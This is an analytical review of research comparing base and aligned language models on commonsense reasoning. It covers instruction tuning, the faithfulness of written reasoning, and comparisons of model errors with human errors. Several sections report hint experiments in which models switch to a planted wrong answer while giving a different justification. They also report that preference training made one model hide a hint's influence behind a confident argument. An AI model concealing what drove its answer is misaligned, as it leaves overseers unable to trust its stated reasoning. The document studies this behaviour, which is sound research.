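If alignment training mainly teaches a model to respond to questions, a base model should catch up once it has examples to imitate. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models, starting from base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Their tasks included WinoGrande, the original Winograd sentences and Social IQa. Without examples, the base models scored close to chance. With examples, they had high and low scores on many of the same tasks as the tuned models. On a group of tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the base models with examples could solve everything the tuned models could.

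They also replaced informative headings such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". Both the tuned and untuned models got worse, although the problem itself had not changed, so the tuned models still relied on familiar wording.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning extends what a base model can do but does not give it fundamentally new abilities. The correlation is only modest support, because any two competent models will tend to do better on easier tasks. It is stronger evidence that the tuned models did not solve additional tasks. But the models were small and had no reinforcement learning on graded answers, so the result may not apply to current models that have had a great deal of it.

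In Krishna Kumar's Llama 3.1 results, the base model also caught up when given examples. The aligned model was ahead by six points on average without examples, but the two were level with eight correct ones. On the ETHOS hate-speech comments, the aligned model led by 66.4% to 40.5% without examples, while the base model led by 75.2% to 66.8% with them. A researcher who tested only without examples might have concluded that alignment training greatly improved the model's judgment about hate speech.

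In *ALERT*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OPT, a family of base models from Meta, on ten reasoning datasets and compared the fine-tuned models with the originals. Fine-tuning helped with analogies and with finding explanations for events, but not with commonsense reasoning. Training on answers alone sometimes made the models worse. Training that included explanations raised the larger model's best score by about 15 points on a measure of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

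The gains in that study did not depend strongly on how much vocabulary the training and test data shared, which counts against simple memorisation. However, a model can also score higher on a measure based on wording by phrasing its answers as the dataset does. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models came to rely on the prompt format used in training, which made them less able to handle other formats.

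### The case against testing base models for reasoning

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of this research starts from a mistake. A base model learns to produce likely text, whether or not the text is correct. They compare such a model to a program that classifies tumours in medical images. If researchers used the program to identify patients' gender and it did worse with older patients, they could not conclude that programs trained to identify gender would have the same weakness.

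A base model may continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect, because good textbooks sometimes give a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A scoring program that reads only the letter would record a reasoning error, even though the text was sensible. When a base model gives a wrong answer, researchers therefore do not know whether it failed at the task or was doing a different one, a problem Chan and colleagues call the instruction-following confound.

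To show how likely text can pass for logic, they gave 13 base models thousands of pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Likely continuation | Is it a valid conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," | "Sam made dinner." | Yes |
| "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," | "Ann had lunch." | No |

In the second case, Sam might have made dinner for some other reason. Most of the models gave the continuation in the table for most prompts of both kinds. A model can produce both answers by finding the name that has appeared only once and repeating the words that followed it. If the test had used only the first kind of prompt, the models would have appeared to reason logically.

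Chan and colleagues conclude that a base model's failures are weak evidence about its ability to reason. They also conclude that researchers cannot assume its errors, or the mechanisms behind its answers, carry over to the aligned model, whose later training rewards correct and helpful responses. They recommend that researchers who study reasoning prioritize aligned models.

Developers now mix questions and correct answers into pretraining data, which blurs the line between base and aligned models, but the rest of the text still contains some bad reasoning. Developers can use base scores to help predict how well a model will do after alignment training, but not to tell how much of a later gain comes from reasoning and how much from following instructions. Giving the base model solved examples may not control for this, because the model may copy only their format or the frequency of their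 labels, as the random-label experiments suggest.

The argument is strong when a model fails but weaker when it succeeds, because how a model acquired an ability does not settle whether it has it. A tumour classifier that reliably identified gender in new images would have that ability even though nobody had trained it to do so. Likewise, a base model that changes its answers correctly across well-designed pairs meets the behavioural definition of reasoning. The logic experiment shows how such pairs can expose a shortcut, but it gives no reason to dismiss a model that passes.

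Likely text and correct text also differ less on some commonsense tasks than on logic tasks. The correct answer in HellaSwag is the most plausible ending, and choosing it under log-likelihood scoring is close to what a base model learns to do. The model does not need to identify the text as a question. The difference is greater when the answer is an option letter or the word "unethical".

Researchers can test directly whether errors survive alignment training. Chan and colleagues gave their logic prompts only to base models, so their experiment does not show that alignment training removes the error. The evidence on biases suggests that some weaknesses survive. Alignment training also does not fully remove the confound between task competence and instruction following. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) cites tests in which even large instruction-tuned models failed to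 follow simple instructions about how to modify an answer. Those models could sometimes solve a problem and still get the task wrong.

### What a fair comparison needs

Giving a base model and an aligned model the same prompt can be unfair, because aligned models learn to answer inside a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. In Liu's test, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B was 48 points less accurate with identical labels than with mixed ones. For the aligned version, the gap was at least 52 points without the chat template but only 18 points with it. Whether alignment training appears to have solved most of the problem or none of it therefore depends on the prompt format. For Qwen2.5 7B, the template reversed the pattern.

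A fair comparison would test both models in plain text and also test the aligned model in its chat template. It would show both models the same options and correct examples, vary the wording of the prompt, and apply the same scoring rule. Log-likelihood scoring avoids penalising a base model for adding unnecessary text, but researchers should also check the answers each model writes, since those are what users see. Yu and colleagues used five prompt templates and reported both the average and the best score, which helps distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that performs poorly in a particular format. Paired questions would help check whether models rely on shortcuts. None of the studies above combines all of these controls on commonsense questions.

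The improvement with arbitrary labels looks most like better reasoning. PaLM and Flan-PaLM received the same examples, and neither could have learned in training what "foo" meant, so the tuned model must have made better use of the prompt. Familiarity with the format may still have helped, because Flan-PaLM's training included prompts with solved examples.

By contrast, the aligned Llama 3.1's lead on questions without examples seems to come from knowing the answer format, since eight examples removed it. Not knowing the format probably also explains why Bigoulaeva and colleagues' base models scored near chance without examples. When a commonsense benchmark gives neither model any examples, knowledge of the format will tend to look like better reasoning.

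For other changes, the evidence fits more than one explanation. Stronger human biases may come from a change in how the model decides or from more consistent attention to the question. Failure to follow flipped labels may come from rigid adherence to the words' usual meanings or from a reasonable interpretation of the instruction. OPT's gains on analogies may come from better reasoning or from wording closer to the reference answers. Giving the base model examples and retesting its biases, or removing the instruction from the flipped-label prompts, would distinguish some of these explanations without new training.

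## Checks on the reasoning that models write out

Aligned models usually write out some steps before they answer. Those steps show how the model reached its answer only if they are faithful to the process that produced it. To show that the model also reasons well, the steps must be sound, meaning that they are correct and support the answer.

Reasoning can be sound without being faithful, as when a student copies an answer and then writes a correct proof of it. It can also be faithful without being sound, as when someone reaches the right answer through a bad argument and reports that argument honestly. Sometimes the written reasoning openly contradicts the answer. In a CommonsenseQA example from *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model was asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. It wrote that murder does not prevent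 people from going to jail and probably causes it, then chose "go to jail".

### Stories that cannot happen

Free text is hard to grade for soundness, so *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced TRIP, a dataset that requires reasons in a fixed form. Each item has two stories that differ by one sentence. In one pair, Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. One version ends with her writing in the book and the other with her hearing the telephone ring. The system has to pick the plausible story, find the two conflicting sentences in the other, and name the physical states behind the conflict. Here, the telephone has no power after Ann unplugs it, but needs power to ring. Every sentence had to be plausible on its own, so a system can't find the answer by spotting a single odd sentence.

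Three measures follow, each stricter than the one before:

accuracy = pairs with the right story ÷ all pairs

consistency = pairs with the right story and the right two sentences ÷ all pairs

verifiability = pairs with the right story, sentences and physical states ÷ all pairs

A system that always had good reasons for its choices would get about the same score on all three. The early systems' scores were much further apart. One built on RoBERTa scored 72.9%, 19.1% and 9.1%. Out of 100 pairs, it picked the right story in about 73, but in about 54 of those it failed to identify the sentences that clashed.

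Part of the gap arises because verifiability is strict. The system chooses among 20 physical attributes, and one wrong state in the relevant sentences fails the whole item, even if the rest of the explanation is good. But strictness cannot explain why the results changed with the training. Storks and colleagues could train their systems on the correct story, the correct sentences and the correct states. When the BERT version learned from all three, it reached 78.3% accuracy on the validation set, with 2.8% consistency and no verifiable answers. When they stopped training it to choose the correct story, accuracy fell only to 73.9%, while consistency rose to 28.0% and verifiability to 9.0%. Training on the label had made the system slightly better at choosing the story but much worse at identifying the reason. Storks and colleagues suggest that it had picked up statistical cues. RoBERTa trained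 only to choose the story reached 97% accuracy.

Scores rose over the next two years. The table adds results from Zhang, Storks and colleagues (2023), in *From Heuristic to Analytic*.

| System | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2021) | 72.9% | 19.1% | 9.1% |
| InstructGPT, explaining before each judgment (2023) | 75.0% | 40.7% | 10.8% |
| InstructGPT, choosing the story and then finding support (2023) | 72.6% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
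| Specially trained system (2023) | 94.3% | 75.4% | 41.1% |

In the first InstructGPT row, the model wrote a free explanation before making each judgment, and the researchers prompted it separately for the story, the sentences and the states. In the second, it chose the story, then the sentences, then the states in one sequence. Verifiability more than doubled, probably in part because the model could focus on sentences it had already picked out. But in that sequence the model chose its story before it wrote anything about physical states, so the states cannot have led to the choice. A high verifiability score therefore shows that a model can justify its answer, but not that the justification came first.

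*Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) reports more recent scores on an Italian dataset modelled on TRIP. Llama 3.1 70B reached 87.6% accuracy, 65.3% consistency and 36.4% verifiability. These figures are not directly comparable with the ones above, because the model judged stories one at a time. The denominators also seem to differ. The accuracy figure matches 312 of all 356 stories, while the other two match 156 and 87 of the 239 impossible ones. If so, when the model found the right sentences, it also named the right physical state 56% of the time.

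Some of the missing points may come from flaws in the dataset. One supposedly impossible story has George put a glass in the microwave and then fill it with water, which is awkward but possible. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about the best current models. Some newer work does not ask models to explain their answers. Gevers and Daelemans, for example, use TRIP as a multiple-choice task scored by log-likelihood.

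### Correct answers with flawed steps

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (January 2026), Advani examined ordinary written reasoning on a larger scale, using 10,734 responses by Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models answered school science questions from ARC, mathematics problems, and factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. Depending on the model, 50 to 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that Advani classed as flawed. The average was 51% on ARC, the closest of the three question sets to a commonsense task.

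Three AI judges (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. The majority score counted, and the response's overall score was the average over its steps:

score = (step 1 + step 2 + … + step n) ÷ n

A response counted as flawed if its score was below 0.8. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missing flaws and raising false alarms. Under this rule, a four-step response with one wrong step counts as flawed because it scores 0.75, but a five-step response with one wrong step doesn't, because it scores exactly 0.8. The rule also treats all steps alike, so a mistake in a side remark lowers the score as much as one in the decisive step.

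The judges' reliability is harder to establish. Advani reports that they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but the judges are AI models and could make the same mistakes, so agreement with people would be better evidence. Advani sorted 1,000 steps marked as flawed by hand into calculation errors, invented facts, leaps of logic and "other", but had no category for sound steps that the judges had wrongly marked down. Even if the judges wrongly gave 0 to only one sound step in ten, about 34% of perfectly sound four-step responses would count as flawed.

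There is also direct evidence that models are unreliable judges of explanations. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write explanations to fit given descriptions, such as reaching the right answer for the wrong reason. Each model then judged whether its own explanation fitted the description. Agreement varied a lot between models and was well short of perfect overall. A disagreement might mean that the model misjudged the explanation or that it had failed to write a properly flawed one, but either would be a concern for a study that relies on AI judges.

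*World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) gives a better-checked estimate for newer models, though it uses physics questions with pictures rather than everyday stories. The models had to state the initial situation, what changes, the result and the answer. A program checked these statements, mostly with fixed rules, for instance that an object accelerates in the direction of the net force. Two people labelled 400 responses without seeing the program's verdicts, and the program matched their labels fairly well, with scores of 0.78 to 0.91 out of 1 on the main checks. Across seven models, the share of correct answers that came with physically invalid reasoning ranged from 18%, for Claude Opus 4.7, to 42%.

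So the problem appears to shrink but not disappear in stronger models. But neither study shows that the correct answers rested on the bad reasoning, although Advani describes them that way. In an example from Advani's paper, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, that this equals 12, and that the answer is 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model probably didn't reach 12 by following its written steps. It may have done a correct calculation that it never wrote down. Finding out requires a test of faithfulness.

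### Cutting, corrupting and planting

Researchers can't directly see what produced an answer, so they change something and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model answers the trophy question in three steps: the trophy has to go inside the suitcase; an object doesn't fit if it is larger than the space; so the trophy is too big.

In one test, the experimenter keeps only the first step of the model's reasoning, or none of it, and makes the model answer immediately. If it still answers "the trophy", it didn't need the remaining steps. If the answers with no reasoning match the answers with full reasoning on 92 of 100 questions, the written steps changed the outcome on at most eight. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model has settled on its answer before the written reasoning begins. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*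 (2026) describes a related pattern, in which a model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on its answer.

Another test inserts an error and lets the model continue from there. If the second step is changed to state that a thing doesn't fit when the space is too large, a model that relies on the text should switch its answer to the suitcase. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes this test from cutting, because cutting shows whether a model needs its written reasoning, while inserting an error shows whether wrong reasoning constrains it. A model might follow the steps even if it doesn't need them.

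Lanham and colleagues made both tests well known in 2023. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), they found that models differed widely in how much they relied on their own reasoning, and that larger, more capable models seemed less faithful. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that can answer without written steps needs them less. The same paper describes later evidence that reliance on the steps depends more on how much computation a problem takes and how the model was trained than on the model's size.

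*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that the effect of an error in the reasoning depends heavily on where the error is. Qwen 2.5 3B received 150 commonsense questions about social, temporal, spatial and causal situations, each with a ready-made chain of reasoning that ended by stating the answer. It was right 82% of the time, and 83% of the time when the researchers corrupted the step just before the end. When the chain ended in a conflicting answer, accuracy fell to 10%, about the same as the 9% it scored with no chain.

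The model was apparently copying the last answer it was given. An experimenter would therefore have concluded that the written reasoning determined the answer if the error was in the final step, but that the reasoning had no effect if the error was one step earlier. Neither result is much evidence of how the model behaves with reasoning it wrote itself, and a 3-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards. Still, the result means that error tests should leave out the stated answer.

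The third kind of test plants a hint, such as a note that someone thinks the answer is the suitcase. In a careful version, *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adds a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. An AI judge then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

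faithfulness score = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a model answers 100 questions correctly, changes its answer on 40 of them after seeing the hint, and mentions the hint's influence in 10 of those 40, its score is 25%. The 60 questions where its answer stayed the same don't count, since there was no influence to report.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used planted cues to show that models could give convincing reasons for an answer without mentioning the cue that had swayed them. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but not by enough to show that their written reasoning was reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested such models with six kinds of hint and found that the share of used hints the models disclosed was often below 20%. *One Faithful Pass Over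 the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that reinforcement learning on correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but that the improvement soon levelled off.

### Hints given to current models

In October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*) ran a hint test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested each model on 60 graduate-level science questions that it answered correctly at least half the time. A simple hint put a wrong answer in the text around the question, inside a tag that marked it as the answer. A complex hint gave a rule, such as one using modular arithmetic, that the model had to work out to find the hinted option.

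They measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option with no hint:

unfaithfulness = rate of following the hint silently − rate of choosing that option anyway

With simple hints, GPT-5.5 took a planted wrong answer and gave some other justification on 38% of the questions it could usually answer. This was the highest rate among the models, and the lowest was 3%, for two open models. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hints more often than GPT-5.5 did, but its written reasoning acknowledged them more often.

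With complex hints, the figure for GPT-5.5 dropped to 0.05, and most other models were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always said so. This fits an idea that Dhoot and colleagues take from earlier work by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, that a model's written steps need not reflect how it reached an answer unless it had to write out the reasoning to get there. The drop in silent following could also mean that the models couldn't decode the hint, or became less willing to use it once they had spelled it out. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

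Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually mentioned what they were doing when they decoded a hint, even if they could decode it without written steps. The researchers estimated how much each model needed written steps by comparing how accurately it decoded a hint with and without them.

A capable model can answer most everyday questions in a single pass. If the pattern from science questions carries over, commonsense tasks are where written reasoning is least likely to show how the model reached its answer. The strategies that Balepur and colleagues found in reasoning written without the question may also not be how the models chose their answers.

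The same paper also has some evidence on alignment training. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints on 100 exam questions to four copies of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The copy trained on example responses followed hints most often but was also the most open about it. It often derived the right answer, noted that the hinted answer was different, and said it was giving in to the hint. After preference training, the model followed hints less often but hid their influence more. It tended to construct an argument that ended at the hinted answer and present this as its own conclusion, without mentioning the conflict. Reinforcement learning on graded answers then made the model more resistant to hints but no more open about them.

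A plausible reason is that people and models comparing two responses prefer a confident argument to an admission that a hint influenced the answer, though the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment covers only one family of models and uses only simple hints. Still, it is a direct example of alignment training making explanations look more like reasoning while making them less informative about what caused an answer.

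### Judging the process instead of the answer

Nwadike and colleagues think that researchers should grade written reasoning anyway. They argue that a model performs a fixed amount of computation in a single pass, so it can't keep searching until it finds a solution. Writing steps removes that limit, because each step can depend on the last and a harder problem can take more of them. If reasoning means that kind of search, the written steps are the natural place to look for it. Researchers could in principle look inside the model instead, but the companies behind many leading models don't give outsiders access.

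They propose testing for unfaithfulness, reporting the results and training against it. They also want separate checks on whether each step is correct, using calculators or proof checkers where possible and AI judges only as a weaker fallback. They cite Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that hint tests are too harsh because they count any unmentioned influence as unfaithful. A hint can change which facts the model brings up in its written steps, and so affect the answer, even if the model never mentions the hint.

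The case for checking written reasoning is good in mathematics, where the steps help produce the answer and a program can check them. It is weaker for the many commonsense questions that, by Nwadike and colleagues' definition, need no search. There may be no process to grade on such a question, and the model writes an explanation because the prompt asked for one. For the trophy sentence, rewording the question or switching "big" to "small" reveals more than anything the model writes about its answer.

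People would also have trouble with these tests. Zhang and colleagues draw on a version of dual-process theory that goes back to work by Wason and Evans in the 1970s. In this version, people often use slow thinking to justify a quick judgment they have already made. Zhang and colleagues add that people rarely explain their physical common sense in terms of the states of objects. Someone who reads that Ann unplugged the telephone and then heard it ring will notice that something is wrong, but may think about electrical power only when asked to explain. By the definition above, that explanation is post-hoc. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model thinks differently from people, and may even be something they have in common.

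An explanation made up afterwards can still be right, so people and models can be compared more sharply on whether their explanations are sound. When a second annotator marked the conflicting sentences in 100 of TRIP's impossible stories, the two sets of marks agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93. Llama 3.1 70B identified the conflict in about 65% of the Italian stories. The annotators' task was easier because they already knew the stories were impossible. A current model told this too might do as well as the annotators, and would then match people at explaining such conflicts, whatever led it to notice them.

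## Comparisons with human answers and human errors

Two models can get the same score but make very different errors. Suppose most people get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and miss the other 20. Two hypothetical models, A and B, also score 80. Sixteen of A's mistakes are on the 20 questions that most people miss, compared with four of B's.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and people both right | 76 | 64 |
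| Model and people both wrong | 16 | 4 |
| Only the model wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Only people wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0 |

A agrees with people on 92 questions and B on 68, but some of that agreement is luck. Two test-takers who each miss a random 20% of questions will both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, which already makes 68. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

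For A, this is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or 0.75. B scores zero, so its errors overlap with people's no more than chance would predict. The wrong options a model picks are further evidence. If A picks people's most common wrong answer on 14 of the 16 questions that both miss, when random wrong picks would match about five times, the same things are probably misleading both.

### Logic problems with believable conclusions

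Content effects let researchers predict where people will make reasoning errors. Given that all students read and some readers write essays, many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. They are less likely to accept the same argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students.

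*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, July 2022) tested whether DeepMind's Chinchilla model makes such errors, using older studies for the human comparison. The published version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), added new data from people and four more models. PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L were base models like Chinchilla, while Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 were instruction-tuned. The team wrote new problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

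The easiest task was language inference. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas", the model or person had to choose whether seas are smaller or bigger than puddles. People and all five models were nearly always right, even when the premise was absurd. In the 2022 version, Chinchilla had done no better than chance on absurd premises. The researchers had since added instructions and shown the model both options, as they did for people. So Chinchilla's early failure depended on the format, and adults did not share it on this task, although it had looked like a human weakness.

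Syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, produced clear content effects in people and in every model. The regression results in the paper's extended version, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), imply these accuracies for three of the models:

| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
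| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

A model that ignored logic and judged conclusions only by whether they were believable would score 100% when belief and logic agree and 0% when they conflict. PaLM 2-M came closest to this pattern. Instruction tuning made little difference here, since Flan-PaLM 2 did about as well overall as its base model, PaLM 2-L. Itzhak and colleagues, by contrast, found stronger belief bias in tuned models.

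The resemblance also held for individual arguments. Among arguments of the same kind, the models' accuracy was about 5 points higher for every 10 points that human accuracy was higher. The models were also less confident about arguments that people took longer to judge.

### The Wason card task

In the Wason selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, people see one side of each of four cards and decide which to turn over to check a rule. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' versions, each card represents a child, with the child's activity on one side and whether they have finished their homework on the other. The rule is that children who are playing games must have finished their homework.

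| Visible side | Could the hidden side break the rule? | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Yes, if the homework is unfinished | Yes |
| Eating dinner | No, the rule covers only children playing games | No |
| Homework is done | No, this child is free to play or not | No |
| Homework is not done | Yes, if the child is playing games | Yes |

An arbitrary version with the same logic uses the rule that a card with a plural word on one side must have a positive emotion on the other. The cards show "crises", "dog", "happiness" and "anxiety". The correct choice is "crises" and "anxiety", but people tend to pick "crises" and "happiness", the two cards that match the categories named in the rule. Even academic mathematicians get fewer than half of such problems right.

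Everyone in the experiment had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six, or 17%. People as a group did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, were right about 38% of the time on realistic rules and 16% on arbitrary ones. The models also did better on realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

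People's and models' errors were less alike. The table gives rough estimates of how often people and models chose each pair of cards on arbitrary rules, calculated from the regression in the extended version. The cards shown are from the plural-word example, but the figures cover all the arbitrary rules.

| Pair chosen | Faster people | Slowest 15% of people | Chinchilla | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
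| Crises, anxiety (correct) | 4% | 12% | 18% | 36% |
| Crises, happiness | 62% | 49% | 25% | 21% |
| Crises, dog | 18% | 20% | 8% | 6% |
| Dog, happiness | 4% | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| Dog, anxiety | 5% | 5% | 22% | 14% |
| Happiness, anxiety | 5% | 11% | 1% | 0% |

Chinchilla and the slower people had fairly similar accuracy, as models A and B did. But about half of Chinchilla's choices paired the useless "dog" card with an emotion, compared with only about 9% of the slower people's.

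Some of the difference comes from the scoring rule. The researchers subtracted the probability of each answer without the question, one of the log-likelihood corrections described earlier. Without that correction, the models' errors were closer to people's in some cases, and PaLM 2-L scored above 75% on every type of rule. People also clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds, while the models were scored on complete answers.

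Lampinen and colleagues found similar content effects in several of Google's then-recent Gemini models. Letting strong models write out their reasoning could reduce the effect, because they improved on arbitrary and nonsense rules, whereas extra time helped people mainly on realistic ones. Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, so they may well show weaker content effects than the models tested, and to that extent be less like people.

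### Questions on which people disagree

Comparing errors requires a correct answer, and on some everyday questions people do not agree on one. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used 4,407 short statements, from "A grain of sand is very small" to proverbs and political claims. They had ratings from 2,046 Americans, each of whom judged 50 statements. For every statement, people answered whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. The researchers put the same questions to 35 instruction-tuned models and gave each person and model a score:

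score = √(share of statements where it sides with the majority × share where it predicts the majority correctly)

Someone who agrees with the majority 81% of the time and predicts the majority's answer 64% of the time scores 72%. The 35 models averaged about the same, 71.9%, and 25 of them scored below the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and much smaller model, matched a 2024 version of GPT-4. The models that users prefer in side-by-side comparisons did not score reliably higher.

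Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether models can predict which statements divide people. They treated a 70% probability of "yes" as a population in which 70% agree, and scored each statement by how close it came to agreement that was unanimous and correctly predicted. Scores from two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The best model's scores correlated with people's at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers compared models with the full human sample but compared the halves only with each other. Applying a standard formula, 2r ÷ (1 + r), to the 0.60 correlation gives about 0.75 for two full samples of people.

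Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%, as if everyone would agree. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that alignment training causes this by rewarding a single good answer. But instruction tuning alone can't explain it, since Falcon-180B and Flan-T5-XXL were also instruction-tuned and were among the models that matched people most closely.

One of the statements was "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Twelve of the 21 people who rated it agreed. If a dataset recorded "agree" as the correct label, the other nine people would be marked wrong, and a model that always answered "agree" would be marked right every time, even though its answers didn't reflect the split in opinion. This is a serious objection to using single labels for proverbs and social judgments, but it matters less for questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. Raters classed nearly two-thirds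 of the 4,407 statements as opinions, and people agreed more about the facts. Almost all the models also scored higher on facts.

Standard benchmarks do contain disputed labels, though. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* reports that for 22.4% of 250 Social IQa and CommonsenseQA questions, the labeled answer was not the option that raters found most plausible when they judged each one separately. One question asks how Ash feels after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. Raters gave "proud" 4.8 out of 5, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the labeled answer.

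That doesn't mean 22.4% of the labels are wrong. When other people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the label on more than 87% of questions. But the disputed questions greatly affect comparisons between models and people:

| Dataset and questions | People match the label | GPT-4 matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, undisputed | 94% | 90% |
| Social IQa, disputed | 71% | 54% |
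| CommonsenseQA, undisputed | 93% | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA, disputed | 70% | 59% |

The disputed questions accounted for more than half of GPT-4's overall shortfall on Social IQa and about four-fifths on CommonsenseQA. These shares are rough because each dataset had only 28 such questions. Still, when a model and people make the same "error" on a question like Ash's, both may be reasoning sensibly.

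*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. If between 40 and 60% said yes, the study treated "ambiguous" as the right answer. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up and it breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused the damage because he broke a rule, although it took the weight of both children.

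GPT-4 did best of the models Nie and colleagues tested, but it gave the same answer as people on only 43% of the 144 stories about causes and 42% of the 62 about morality. Always answering "ambiguous" would have matched people on 47% of the moral stories. On the moral stories where people mostly agreed, GPT-4 was clearly better than chance at telling "yes" from "no", so it probably did poorly overall partly because it had trouble recognising which stories divide people. Nie and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of a story, such as a broken rule or an unavoidable harm, changed the answers. These effects were quite different for the models than for people.

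Training on human preferences did not reliably increase agreement with people. Agreement on the moral stories fell from 32% to 20% between a version of GPT-3.5 without reinforcement learning from human feedback and a later one with it. Agreement on causes rose from 38% to 41%, well within the margin of error. All these models are now old, but the method is still useful because it can show that a model reached the same answer as people by giving weight to different factors.

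### Impossible and merely unlikely events

People easily see that a guest could discover the cure for a disease, however unlikely that is, and that a medication could not. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 35 base models give the possible event a higher probability. Each English test had 154 pairs of sentences that differed in one word. The results for Llama 3 8B in the table show how much the choice of word mattered. The endings complete a sentence about who or what discovered the cure.

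| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible sentence more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Stamp | 100% |
| Doctor | Medication | 98% |
| Patient | Stamp | 96% |
| Patient | Medication | 76% |
| Guest | Stamp | 79% |
| Guest | Medication | 31% |

The model usually preferred an impossible sentence containing a word that fit the topic, such as "medication", to a possible one containing a word that didn't, such as "guest". No model beat chance on this comparison in English or in a smaller Mandarin test, and larger models were not reliably better. Association with the topic evidently influenced the results strongly, much as the words "racecar" and "fast" could give away the answer to a Winograd question.

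This is weaker evidence about whether models know what is possible, because a medication may well be a more likely subject than a guest in a sentence about a cure, even if the sentence is odd. The study did not ask any aligned model whether the event could happen. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones but rated both as having almost no chance of happening. So, at least for people, judging what kind of event a sentence describes is different from judging how probable it is. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models' internal activity separates such categories more reliably than earlier work had suggested and can be used to predict how people sort them.

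People's immediate expectations can also follow association. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read about an art museum and then about waiting in a long "line". "Painting" and "toothbrush" are equally impossible in place of "line", but readers were more prepared for "painting". A base model's probabilities may therefore resemble a reader's first expectations more than their considered judgment.

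### What shared errors can show

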